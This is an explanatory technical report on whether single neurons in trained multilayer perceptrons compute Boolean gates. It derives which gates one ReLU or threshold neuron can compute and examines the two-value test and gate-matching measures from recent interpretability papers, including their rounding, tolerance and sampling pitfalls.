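# Do individual neurons in trained multilayer perceptrons compute Boolean gates, and how can that be measured?

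## Neurons, Boolean gates and which gates one neuron can compute

A Boolean gate is a function that turns true/false inputs into a single true/false output. An AND gate, for example, outputs true only when both inputs are true. Engineers build digital circuits by wiring gates together, and since the 1940s researchers have asked whether the units of a neural network are gates too. The question now is whether individual neurons compute gates in networks whose weights come from training, where no designer has assigned any neuron a job, and how to tell if they do.

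A neuron that computed a Boolean gate would be unusually easy to audit. With two binary inputs there are only four cases to check, and if the neuron's output matches AND in all four, its behaviour on binary inputs is fully known. If every neuron computed a gate, a person could read the whole network as a circuit diagram, gate by gate. With that kind of certificate in mind, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, examined small trained networks that completed logical truth tables almost perfectly, and found that roughly 80% of the neurons could not be computing any gate. How surprising that figure is depends on what a single neuron can compute, which can be worked out with elementary algebra.

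### Truth tables and the sixteen gates

A truth table lists a function's output for every combination of its inputs. With B binary inputs, the table has 2^B rows, and each row can hold either output, so there are 2^(2^B) different functions: 16 for two inputs, 256 for three, and 65,536 for four. If 1 means true and 0 means false, we can group the sixteen two-input gates by how many of their four rows have an output of 1.

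One gate, constant FALSE, has no true rows. Four gates are true in exactly one row: AND, NOR (true when both inputs are false), and the two gates that require one input to be true and the other false. Six are true in two rows. Four of these six copy or negate one input and ignore the other. The remaining two are XOR, which is true when the inputs differ, and XNOR, which is true when they match. Four gates are true in three rows, among them OR and NAND (the negation of AND). Constant TRUE is true in all four rows. Li and colleagues include constants and copies so that the sixteen gates cover functions of one input or none. A neuron that never responds to any input therefore counts as constant FALSE.

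This report covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of feedforward network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result, z, through an activation function. The step function outputs 1 when z reaches a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The step function is older and closer to logic, but it is flat everywhere except at its jump, so ordinary gradient-based training has no slope to use for adjusting the weights, whereas ReLU has a slope whenever the neuron is active, meaning z is positive.

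### The threshold neuron

The idea that neurons are gates goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). McCulloch and Pitts argued that because a nerve cell either fires or does not, "the activity of any neuron may be represented as a proposition". Their model neuron fires when a fixed number of its excitatory inputs are active at once and no inhibitory input is active.

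A unit with two excitatory inputs computes AND if it needs both to be active to fire, and OR if it needs only one. Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, builds NOT from a source that is always on and an inhibitory input that can silence the unit. The always-on source is necessary because a unit that only reacts to its inputs cannot fire when all of them are off. In a modern neuron, the bias replaces this source. Dehghani also points out that the textbook "McCulloch-Pitts neuron", which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, is a later generalization of the 1943 version. In the 1943 version, any active inhibitory input prevents the unit from firing, whereas a negative weight only subtracts from the sum.

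Networks of these units can compute every Boolean function. One method, which works for any function, assigns a unit to each true row of the truth table, makes that unit fire on that row alone, and joins the units with an OR. A function of 20 inputs can need more than a million units this way, according to the course notes *Building Logic from Neurons*.

A single threshold unit cannot compute every Boolean function. The standard counterexample is XOR, which no choice of weights and threshold can produce. Suppose a unit with weights w1 and w2 outputs 1 exactly when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is at least a threshold t. XOR is 1 at (1,0) and (0,1), so w1 and w2 must each be at least t. It is 0 at (0,0), where the sum is zero, so t must be positive. Then w1 + w2 is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit also outputs 1 at (1,1), where XOR is 0.

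The same argument can be drawn on a square whose corners are the four rows of the truth table. A threshold unit divides the square with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side of it. For AND, the line x1 + x2 = 1.5 cuts off the corner (1,1); for OR, the line x1 + x2 = 0.5 cuts off (0,0). The corners where XOR is true are diagonally opposite, and no line separates them from the other two. Functions whose true and false corners can be separated this way are called linearly separable, or threshold functions.

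Of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, all but XOR and its negation XNOR are threshold functions. But the share drops from 14 of 16 to 104 of 256 (about 41%) for three inputs and 1,882 of 65,536 (just under 3%) for four, based on the counts in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*.

### What changes with ReLU

Unlike a step unit, a ReLU neuron outputs the amount by which its sum exceeds the threshold, and this changes which gates it can compute. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes AND exactly. Its sums at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are −1, 0, 0 and 1, so its outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The obvious attempt at OR, ReLU(x1 + x2), fails because its outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a gate can have only two output values.

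Choosing better weights does not help. A neuron with weights w1 and w2 and bias b has the sum b at (0,0), b + w1 at (1,0), b + w2 at (0,1) and b + w1 + w2 at (1,1). The sums at opposite corners add up to 2b + w1 + w2 on both diagonals. Conversely, any four numbers with equal diagonal totals come from some choice of weights and bias. For the outputs to be exactly 0 and 1, the sum must be exactly 1 at every true corner and zero or less at every false corner. Checking these conditions for each of the sixteen gates shows which ones the neuron can compute.

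- **No true corner, or four.** Zero weights give both constants, with bias 0 for FALSE and bias 1 for TRUE.
- **One true corner.** That corner has sum 1. Give its two neighbours sum 0 and the opposite corner sum −1, and both diagonals total 0. All four gates of this kind are possible.
- **Two neighbouring true corners.** Give these corners sum 1 and the other two sum 0. Each diagonal then contains one corner of each sort and totals 1, so the four gates that copy or negate an input are possible.
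- **Two opposite true corners.** Their diagonal totals 2, while the other diagonal can total at most 0. XOR and XNOR are impossible.
- **Three true corners.** One diagonal consists of two true corners and totals 2. The other contains a true corner with sum 1, so its remaining corner must also have sum 1, although the gate requires a false output there. OR, NAND and the other two gates of this kind are impossible.

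One neuron can therefore compute ten (2 + 4 + 4) of the sixteen gates. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, prove that one neuron cannot compute OR or XOR of two or more inputs. The limit on OR also appears in working code. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, sets network weights by hand and uses one neuron each for NOT, AND and NOR, but two for OR, where the second neuron negates the NOR computed by the first.

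Requiring outputs of 0 and 1 is stricter than necessary, though, because the next layer can multiply a neuron's output by any weight, including a negative one, and add a bias. A neuron that outputs 0 for true and 3.7 for false therefore carries the same information as one that outputs 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) outputs 1 at (0,0) and 0 at the other three corners, so it is NOR under the usual code and OR if an output of 0 means true and 1 means false. Reversing the output code turns each gate with one true corner into a gate with three, which adds four gates and brings the total to 14.

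A single neuron still cannot compute XOR. Suppose it outputs p on one diagonal and a different value q on the other. If p and q are both positive, they equal the underlying sums, so the diagonals total 2p and 2q. These totals must be equal, so p = q, which is a contradiction. If one of them is zero, the sums on its diagonal total at most zero while those on the other total more than zero, so the totals again cannot be equal. The same argument rules out XNOR.

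| Gate | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | A single ReLU neuron for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALSE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) |
| x1 AND x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
| x1 AND NOT x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ReLU(x1 − x2) |
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ReLU(x1) |
| NOT x1 AND x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ReLU(x2 − x1) |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ReLU(x2) |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| x1 OR x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), code reversed |
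| NOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) |
| XNOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| NOT x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ReLU(1 − x2) |
| x1 OR NOT x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ReLU(x2 − x1), code reversed |
| NOT x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ReLU(1 − x1) |
| NOT x1 OR x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ReLU(x1 − x2), code reversed |
| NAND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), code reversed |
| TRUE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ReLU(1) |

### More than two inputs

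With two inputs, a ReLU neuron with a free choice of code can compute the same fourteen threshold functions as a step unit. The sets of gates they can compute first differ at three inputs.

A ReLU neuron with binary inputs and outputs computes an AND of some of its inputs or their negations. If the outputs are only 0 and 1, and the neuron is active somewhere, then the largest value its sum takes is 1. The sum is largest exactly when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0, so the neuron computes an AND of these conditions and ignores inputs with zero weight. Sun, Ching and Akutsu (2026), in *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this equivalence to extend known results about networks of AND gates to ReLU networks.

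Each input can appear in the AND as itself, negated, or not at all, which gives 3^n functions of n inputs, and constant FALSE adds one more. Reversing the code adds the negation of each of these functions, except for the constants and single-input gates, whose negations are already counted. No other functions are possible, because a neuron with two different positive outputs has a sum that takes only two values, which happens only when a single input has a nonzero weight.

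| Inputs | Boolean functions | One step unit | One ReLU neuron, outputs 0 and 1 | One ReLU neuron, any two values in either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 28 | 48 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 82 | 154 |

A majority vote among three inputs is one of the functions that a step unit can compute but a single ReLU neuron cannot, if the output must be 0 or 1. The step unit checks whether x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 2. The corresponding ReLU neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1), outputs 1 when two inputs are on and 2 when all three are. *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) includes the observation that two ReLU units can simulate any threshold unit on binary inputs. For the majority vote, subtracting ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) from the first neuron's output gives the correct result, so the two neurons compute the gate together.

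### Possible weights and trained weights

Some of the gates in the first table tolerate small errors in the weights and others do not. If any positive output may stand for true, a neuron computes AND whenever its sum is positive at (1,1) and negative at the other three corners, so it still computes AND after a small enough change to the weights. But a neuron copies one input exactly only if the weight on the other input is exactly zero. ReLU(x1 + 0.01·x2) is a copy of x1 for most practical purposes, yet it outputs four different values (0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01). With any number of inputs, a neuron that is active on two rows of the truth table gives them equal outputs only if its weights satisfy an exact equation. Gradient descent adjusts weights in small real-valued steps, which ordinarily won't make them satisfy such an equation, so we would expect most two-valued neurons in a trained first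 layer to be active on at most one row.

These limits apply to what a neuron computes from its immediate inputs, when those inputs are binary. Deeper in a network, a neuron can compute XOR of the network's original inputs because it receives values that earlier layers have computed from them. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, write XOR as ReLU(ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)). Over the four rows, the two inner neurons output 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 0, 1, and the outer neuron combines them into 0, 1, 1, 0. The second inner neuron computes AND. The first counts how many inputs are on, so it takes three values and is not a gate under any code. Bates uses a longer construction in which every neuron is a gate. The first layer computes AND and NOR, the second negates them to give NAND and OR, and the third computes the AND of those two.

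Both networks give the correct output for every row of the truth table, so correct outputs alone don't show what the individual neurons compute. Even Ghoukasian and Kratsios, who compile their networks from explicit circuits, assign meanings to small groups of neurons and don't claim that each neuron has its own.

A person chose the weights in both XOR networks. Dehghani makes the same distinction about the 1943 model, noting that a proof that a circuit exists for some function does not provide a method for finding it from examples. Likewise, that one neuron can compute AND, or OR in reversed code, shows only that suitable weights exist. Training adjusts weights to reduce error in the network's final output, and an ordinary error measure does not reward a hidden neuron for taking two values. Finding out whether training produces gates anyway requires recording each neuron's output on every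 row of the truth table.

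## Testing whether a neuron takes only two values

The claim that a neuron computes a Boolean gate has three versions of increasing strength. The weakest is that the neuron has only two output values, so one can stand for true and the other for false. A stronger claim is that these values also match the truth table of a particular gate, such as AND or NOR. The strongest adds that the rest of the network uses the neuron as that gate, so switching its output from false to true changes the network's answer as a circuit diagram would predict.

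A neuron can meet one of these criteria without meeting the next. ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) outputs 1 when all three inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so it has two values, but no two-input gate has that pattern. ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) matches AND, but if all its outgoing weights are zero, it has no effect on the network's output. A neuron with three or more values can't match a gate directly, but it may match one after its outputs are thresholded to 0 and 1. Counting values takes the least computation of the three checks and doesn't require a list of candidate gates.

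### The definition and a simpler equivalent

Li and colleagues wanted a test that every Boolean circuit would pass automatically and that would also work on neurons with real-valued outputs. They test for a property they call Boolean neuronal representability (BNR). A neuron u in a network with B binary inputs has BNR if there is an injective map to {0, 1} from the set of values u(x) takes over all 2^B inputs x, which means that u takes at most two distinct values. A layer has BNR if all its neurons do.

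The map from outputs to truth values is injective, so it loses no information. Suppose 0.4 and 2.1 both mapped to "true". A later neuron could still respond differently to them, so a circuit diagram that recorded only "true" would leave out information that might affect the answer.

An equivalent condition is that the neuron takes at most two distinct values. If it takes three or more, any map from those values to {0, 1} sends at least two of them to the same element, by the pigeonhole principle, so no injective map exists. If it takes one or two, mapping its value at the all-zeros input to 1 and the other value, if there is one, to 0 gives an injective map.

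Li and colleagues use this map as their standard recoding. The AND neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 0 at (0,0), so the map recodes 0 as "true" and the neuron is labeled NAND. Both codes are equally valid, so the property determines a neuron's function only up to negation.

Even for a neuron deep in the network, the 2^B inputs are those of the whole network, and the neuron's immediate inputs need not be binary. In the XOR network of Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, for example, the output neuron receives a count of 0, 1 or 2, but its outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so it passes the test.

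To score a whole network, Li and colleagues compute the share of two-valued neurons in each layer and average the shares over the layers, which gives what they call BNR density. Each layer has equal weight, regardless of its width. In the XOR network, one of the two hidden neurons and the single output neuron are two-valued, so the density is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75, although the share of two-valued neurons in the whole network is two thirds. In their experiments, they average over hidden layers only.

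### Counting values over the truth table

The test takes a few lines of code, which run the trained network on all 2^B inputs, record the neuron's output for each, round the outputs to six decimal places, and count the distinct values. The neuron passes if there are one or two.

| Neuron | Distinct outputs | Passes? | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2, with no activation function | 0, 1, 2 | No | The number of inputs that are on |
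| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0, 1 | Yes | AND |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 + 0.01·x3 − 1) | 0, 0.01, 1, 1.01 | No | AND, with a slight leak from x3 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) | 0, 1, 2 | No | A majority vote, once a threshold is applied |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) | 0, 1 | Yes | AND of three inputs |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) | 0 | Yes | Nothing: it never activates |

A reader might want to excuse the failures in the third and fourth rows. With a stray weight of 0.01 on x3, the neuron is still an AND gate for most purposes, since thresholding its output at 0.5 recovers AND exactly. Any threshold between 0 and 1 likewise recovers the majority vote. Both neurons fail the test because their outputs contain information beyond the logical answer.

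The last row shows the opposite case, a dead neuron, which is a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every input. It passes the test because it takes only one value, but it gives the next layer no information about the input. A high pass rate could therefore mean that many neurons compute gates or that many are dead.

Neurons that fail the test can also be part of a module that computes a gate exactly. Ghoukasian and Kratsios build OR from two neurons as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of inputs that are on. With two inputs, the first neuron outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 and fails, while the second computes AND and passes. With three or more inputs, both neurons fail, although their difference is still OR on every row. Their module for an AND of r inputs is ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r). Both of its neurons pass, but the second is dead on binary inputs because s is never more than r. A module's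 score is therefore weak evidence of whether the module computes a gate.

The count also doesn't depend on which function the neuron computes or how many inputs that function has. A neuron that computed any of the 256 Boolean functions of three inputs would pass, and so would a deep neuron that computed the parity of twenty inputs, which is far from a simple gate.

However, pass rates depend heavily on the activation function, so they are hard to compare between networks that use different ones. Step units output only 0 or 1, so, as Li and colleagues point out, a network made of them has a density of 1 even if its weights are random. The sigmoid function, which squeezes any sum into the range between 0 and 1, is strictly increasing, so a sigmoid neuron has as many values as it has distinct sums. If it has only one or two distinct sums, as when a single input has a nonzero weight, it passes.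 With three or more, it can pass only because of rounding, for example when every sum has an absolute value above about 14.5, so that all its outputs round to exactly 0 or 1.

### Why first-layer ReLU neurons seldom pass

ReLU lies between these two extremes because it maps all negative sums to zero and keeps positive sums distinct. Li and colleagues give examples of ReLU neurons that fail the test and prove that most neurons with random weights and no bias fail it. The derivation below is this report's own, allows any bias, and identifies the neurons that pass.

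A first-layer neuron with B binary inputs (B ≥ 2), weights w1 to wB, and bias b gives two different input vectors the same sum only if its weights satisfy an exact equation. If the vectors differ only in x1, the equation is w1 = 0. If they differ only in x1 and x2, it is w1 = w2 when x1 and x2 change in opposite directions and w1 = −w2 when they change in the same direction. In general, some of the weights, each with a plus or minus sign, must add up to zero. There are (3^B − 1)/2 such equations: 4 for two inputs, 40 for four, and 29,524 for ten.

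We call the weights generic if they satisfy none of these equations. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are generic with probability 1, and gradient descent usually keeps them generic.

With generic weights, all 2^B sums are different. ReLU replaces the sums at or below zero with 0 and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so a neuron that is active on k of the 2^B inputs has k different positive outputs, plus the value 0 if at least one input leaves it inactive. If every input activates it, it has 2^B values, which is at least four. Otherwise it has k + 1 values, which is two or fewer only when k is 0 or 1. So the neuron passes only if it is dead or active on exactly one input.

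A neuron that is active on only one row computes an AND of all B inputs, possibly with some of them negated. With ten inputs, an AND of just two, such as "x1 AND x2", is true on 256 of the 1,024 rows, and the neuron must give the same positive output on all of them. Switching x3 on or off in one of those rows changes the sum by w3, so w3 must be exactly zero, as must the weights on the other seven unused inputs. A first-layer neuron that has learned to rely almost entirely on two of its ten inputs will therefore still fail the two-value test unless training has set the other eight weights to exactly zero.

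A designer can instead build the two-input limit into the network. In the circuit model that Li and colleagues propose as an alternative to MLPs, each gate takes exactly two values from the previous layer, so there are no leftover weights to check.

How close the bias must be to the right value depends on the neuron's smallest weight in absolute value. Let M be the neuron's largest possible sum, which is the bias plus all the positive weights. Flipping the input with the smallest absolute weight lowers the sum from M by that amount and gives the next largest sum. The neuron is therefore dead if M is zero or less, and active on exactly one row if M is positive but no larger than the smallest absolute weight.

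For example, take a neuron with weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.35 and 0.2. The positive weights add up to 1.45, so the neuron is dead for any bias up to −1.45. For biases above −1.45 and up to −1.25, it is active on only one row, (1,0,1,1), and so takes two values. At −1.2 it takes three, with outputs of 0.25 on that row, 0.05 on (1,0,1,0), and 0 everywhere else. It also takes more than two values at every higher bias. The range of biases where it takes exactly two values is therefore only 0.2 wide, which equals the smallest weight in absolute value.

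The same calculation gives an exact test for any first-layer ReLU neuron, generic or not, without running the network. The neuron passes if it has at most one nonzero weight, or if M is no larger than its smallest nonzero weight in absolute value. Otherwise it fails, because flipping the inputs for that smallest weight and any other nonzero weight produces at least three different outputs. The near-AND in the table has M = 1.01 and a smallest weight of 0.01, so it fails, while ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has 1 for both and passes. Checking a neuron with a thousand inputs takes at most about a thousand additions and comparisons.

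### Deeper layers

This argument requires each row of the truth table to give the neuron different inputs. That is true in the first layer, but the first layer's outputs may be identical on several rows, and later neurons then receive the same inputs on those rows.

Suppose a layer consists of a single neuron h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(0.7 − 0.5·h). The second neuron outputs 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 across the truth table, so it passes the two-value test, and it has the pattern of NAND. Small changes to 0.7 or 0.5 would shift these outputs slightly, but there would still be only two distinct values. So a deeper neuron with generic weights can be active on most of the truth table and still pass, provided the layer before it has already merged the rows into few enough groups.

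With generic weights, two rows give a deeper neuron the same sum only if every neuron in the previous layer has the same output on both. We might therefore expect pass rates to rise with depth in networks where early neurons are often inactive, even if training doesn't favor gates. Li and colleagues find a higher share of two-valued neurons across all hidden layers than in the first, but we can't identify the cause from their averages alone.

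The quick test on the weights doesn't carry over to deeper layers either, and there is reason to doubt that any general shortcut will. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) gives a method for turning any Boolean circuit into an MLP. (Some of the MLP's intermediate units, the ReLU gates, "do not necessarily output 0 or 1", so this network also implements a circuit without every neuron being two-valued.) Suppose we take such an MLP, whose output c is 0 or 1, and add two new inputs, y1 and y2. One new neuron computes c AND y1, another computes c AND y2, and a final neuron outputs the first result plus twice the second.

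The final neuron passes the test only if the original circuit is false on every input, because it then always outputs 0. If the circuit is true on any input, the neuron can output 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it fails. A fast test that worked for all neurons would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a circuit can ever output true. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many other hard problems. Particular trained networks may be much easier to test than this worst case, but in general the safe approach is to go through the truth table.

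### Rounding and tolerance

Rounding is necessary because computers store most numbers inexactly. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0, so a ReLU neuron with that sum as its input would output a tiny positive number when it should output 0. Without rounding, the test would count such errors as extra values.

However, the choice of six decimal places can affect the result. Many neural networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers above 16 are at least 0.0000019 apart. If two outputs of that size should be equal but differ in their last binary digit, they still differ after rounding, and the neuron may fail the test because of numerical noise. Rounding can also separate very close numbers on either side of a boundary. For example, 0.12345649 becomes 0.123456, while 0.12345651 becomes 0.123457.

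Small outputs can cause the opposite error, making a neuron pass the test when it should fail. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network still computes the same function. But if we scale down the majority neuron from the table by a factor of ten million, its outputs become 0, 0.0000001 and 0.0000002. These all round to zero, so the neuron, which failed before scaling, now passes as dead. Dividing each neuron's outputs by the largest of them before rounding would remove this dependence on scale.

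Li and colleagues also ran a more lenient version of the test. They split a neuron's outputs at their median, took the median of each half as a center, and passed the neuron if every output was within 0.001 of the nearer center. A neuron whose outputs form two tight clusters should pass this version, but whether it does depends on what "half" means, which the description leaves ambiguous.

One reading is to sort the outputs and cut the list in half. AND's outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the halves are (0, 0) and (0, 1), with centers 0 and 0.5. The output 1 is 0.5 away from the nearer center, so a perfect AND gate fails the lenient test even though it passes the strict one. The other reading is to put outputs at or below the median in one group and the rest in the other. AND's median is 0, so the groups are (0, 0, 0) and (1), with centers 0 and 1, and AND passes.

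| Neuron | Outputs over the truth table | Rounded count | 0.001, equal halves | 0.001, split by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A deeper neuron that computes NAND | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A dead neuron | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| ReLU(x1 + 0.0005·x2) | 0, 0.0005, 1, 1.0005 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
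| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.0005·x3 − 1) | 0 (six times), 0.9995, 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 + 0.0005·x3 − 1) | 0 (four times), 0.0005 (twice), 1, 1.0005 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both readings reject some neurons that have two well-separated values. If the outputs are split into equal halves, such a neuron passes only if the rarer value fills more than a quarter of the truth table, which excludes every AND of two or more inputs. If they are split by value, AND passes but NAND doesn't, because NAND's median is its upper value and all four outputs end up in the same group. The neurons in the last two rows of the table are equally close to AND and differ only in the sign of a stray weight, but only one passes. Sorting the outputs and cutting at the widest gap would avoid these problems.

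The paper names the source files behind its experiments but doesn't link to a public repository, so the rule the code actually used remains uncertain. Averaged over hidden layers, the pass rates with tolerance are within 0.001 of those with rounding. If the code split by value, this suggests that few neurons narrowly missed having two values, though a lopsided near-miss like the one in the table's last row could have gone undetected.

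If the code used equal halves, neurons active on a single row would pass with rounding and fail with tolerance. The agreement would then mean that there were few such neurons, unless gains and losses happened to cancel out. Most of the neurons that passed would have been constant or split fairly evenly between their two values. In the first layer, an even split would require exact zeros among the weights, so constant neurons would be more likely there. Anyone repeating the experiment could settle this by recording how many rows have each value for each passing neuron.

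### When there are too many inputs to check

Each additional input doubles the number of rows in the truth table. Twenty inputs give 1,048,576 rows, which an ordinary computer can check quickly for a small network, but thirty give more than a billion and forty more than a trillion. For first-layer neurons, the test on their weights makes the table unnecessary. For deeper neurons, the practical alternative is to check a random sample of rows.

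Ghoukasian and Kratsios measure how accurately their networks complete truth tables by checking every row for tasks with 12 or 15 inputs and 131,072 random rows for tasks with 20 or more. They check the networks' final answers, but the same approach works for the values of a hidden neuron.

Suppose a first batch of inputs has produced two values, 0 and 1.3. We then draw m new inputs at random, with every row equally likely on each draw, and count any output other than 0 or 1.3 as a disagreement. A single disagreement proves that the neuron takes at least three values. If there are none, the neuron may still take a third value on rows the sample missed, but we can put an upper bound on how common those rows are.

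If a fraction p of all rows produce a disagreement, the chance of seeing none in m draws is (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). This chance is no more than δ once p reaches ln(1/δ)/m. So if the sample contains no disagreement, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that the disagreement rate is below ln(1/δ)/m. For δ = 0.05, this limit is about 0.1% with 3,000 draws and about 0.002% with 131,072.

These figures are for one neuron chosen in advance. When we test many neurons, at least one is more likely to pass by chance, so we replace δ with δ divided by the number of neurons. For 100 neurons and 3,000 draws, this raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.25%. The new inputs also have to be separate from the batch that produced the two values. Otherwise, the values would fit the sample partly because we chose them to.

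An error rate below 0.1% gives almost no information about some gates. An AND of 20 inputs is true on only one of its 1,048,576 rows, and a random sample of 3,000 would miss that row about 99.7% of the time. We would then correctly conclude that the neuron takes at most two values, but we would mistake a working gate for a dead neuron. To have a 95% chance of seeing the true row, we would need about 3.1 million random draws, three times as many as it takes to check every row once.

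Sampling can also produce a wrong verdict. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + … + x20 − 18) outputs 1 on the 20 rows where exactly 19 inputs are on, 2 on the row where all 20 are on, and 0 everywhere else. It takes three values, so it should fail the test. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 rows activate it, however, and 3,000 random draws would miss all of them about 94% of the time. If the neuron were in the first layer, its weights would show that it fails, because M is 2 and the smallest weight is 1. This check isn't available for a similar neuron deeper in the network.

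The limit on the disagreement rate also assumes that every row is equally likely, which may not match the inputs a network receives. For example, if x1 and x2 mark two of three categories, they are never both 1. On the three rows that occur, ReLU(x1 + x2) outputs 0, 1 and 1, so it takes two values and computes OR. It fails the test of Li and colleagues only because it outputs 2 on the fourth row, which the network would never receive.

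## Matching a neuron to a named gate

Counting the distinct values a neuron outputs shows whether it could be a gate, but not which one. ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) both take two values, so we tell them apart by comparing their outputs with the truth tables of AND and NOR. Because we threshold the outputs first, the comparison can also identify neurons that are almost gates, such as the AND neuron with a small weight on x3.

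### The matching procedure

We first choose candidate inputs, the signals that the gate might take. We then binarize the neuron by comparing its output on each row of the truth table with a threshold to get a 0 or 1. Finally, we compare the resulting column with each of the sixteen gates on each pair of candidates, and record the highest share of rows on which any gate matches the neuron.

For neurons in the first hidden layer, Li and colleagues use the network's input bits as candidates. If û is the binarized version of neuron u, its best-match accuracy is

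bestAcc(u) = max over p of Pr[û(x) = p(x)],

where all 2^B inputs x are equally likely, and p can be any input bit, its negation, or any of the sixteen gates applied to two different input bits. Two numbers summarize the layer. The share of neurons with a best-match accuracy of exactly 1 is called primHit, and the average accuracy over all neurons is primBest.

Their second version compares each binarized neuron with gates applied to pairs of binarized neurons in the previous layer, then averages the layers' scores. A deep neuron that computes the AND of two neurons below it can match a gate exactly, even if it depends on every input bit. The definition doesn't specify what to compare the first hidden layer with, though the input bits are the natural choice.

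We can find the best gate for each pair of candidates without trying all sixteen. We sort the rows into four groups by the values of the two candidates and take the more common value of û in each group. Those four values form a gate's truth table, and no other gate agrees with û on more rows. For example, suppose û is the majority vote of three inputs, and the candidates are x1 and x2. When both are off, the vote is always false, and when both are on, it is always true. In each of the two groups where they differ, the vote equals x3, so any gate gets one of the group's two rows wrong. The best accuracy is therefore 6 rows out of 8, or 75%.

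A neuron can have a high best-match accuracy without computing anything close to a two-input gate, because the sixteen gates include the two constants. An AND of ten inputs is true on only one row of 1,024, so constant FALSE agrees with it on 99.9% of rows. The parity of three inputs, which is true when an odd number of them are on, gets the lowest possible score, 50%, because knowing any two of its inputs doesn't help predict its output. Neither function is a two-input gate, and their scores differ so much mainly because the AND is nearly always false.

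Exact matches are much less likely to happen by chance, at least when neurons are compared with gates on the input bits. With four inputs, only 70 of the 65,536 possible Boolean functions are candidates (2 constants, 8 inputs and negations, and 10 more for each of the six pairs). In the layerwise version, the number of candidates grows with the width of the previous layer. Twelve neurons make 66 pairs and up to 686 different functions, so a wide layer allows more coincidental matches.

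### A threshold at the all-zero input

All of this depends on the threshold. Li and colleagues use the neuron's own output on the all-zero input:

û(x) = 1 if u(x) ≥ u(0), and û(x) = 0 otherwise.

The rule needs no tuning, and multiplying a neuron's output by a positive number doesn't change the result. But the rule also determines which gates the procedure can find. Li and colleagues don't work out these consequences, so the analysis below derives them from the paper's definitions.

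A binarized neuron is true when its value u is at least u(0), its value on the all-zero input, so every neuron is true on that input. In the first layer, both candidate inputs are 0 there, so a neuron can exactly match only a gate that outputs 1 at (0,0). This rules out eight of the sixteen gates, whatever the neuron's weights or activation function: AND, OR, XOR, constant FALSE, the copies of x1 and x2, and the two gates that require one input to be on and the other off.

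ReLU rules out two more gates. A first-layer neuron has weights w and bias b. If b is zero or negative, the neuron outputs 0 on the all-zero input. No other output can be lower, so û is true on every row and the neuron becomes constant TRUE. If b is positive, the output is at least b exactly when w·x ≥ 0, so the size of b no longer affects û.

For two inputs, this leaves the signs of w1, w2 and w1 + w2 to check. NAND would require two nonnegative weights with a negative sum, and XNOR would require two negative weights with a nonnegative sum, so both are impossible. The only gates left are TRUE, NOR, NOT x1, NOT x2, "x1 OR NOT x2" and "NOT x1 OR x2". Adding more inputs doesn't make any other gate on x1 and x2 possible, because the rows where the extra inputs are off impose the same conditions.

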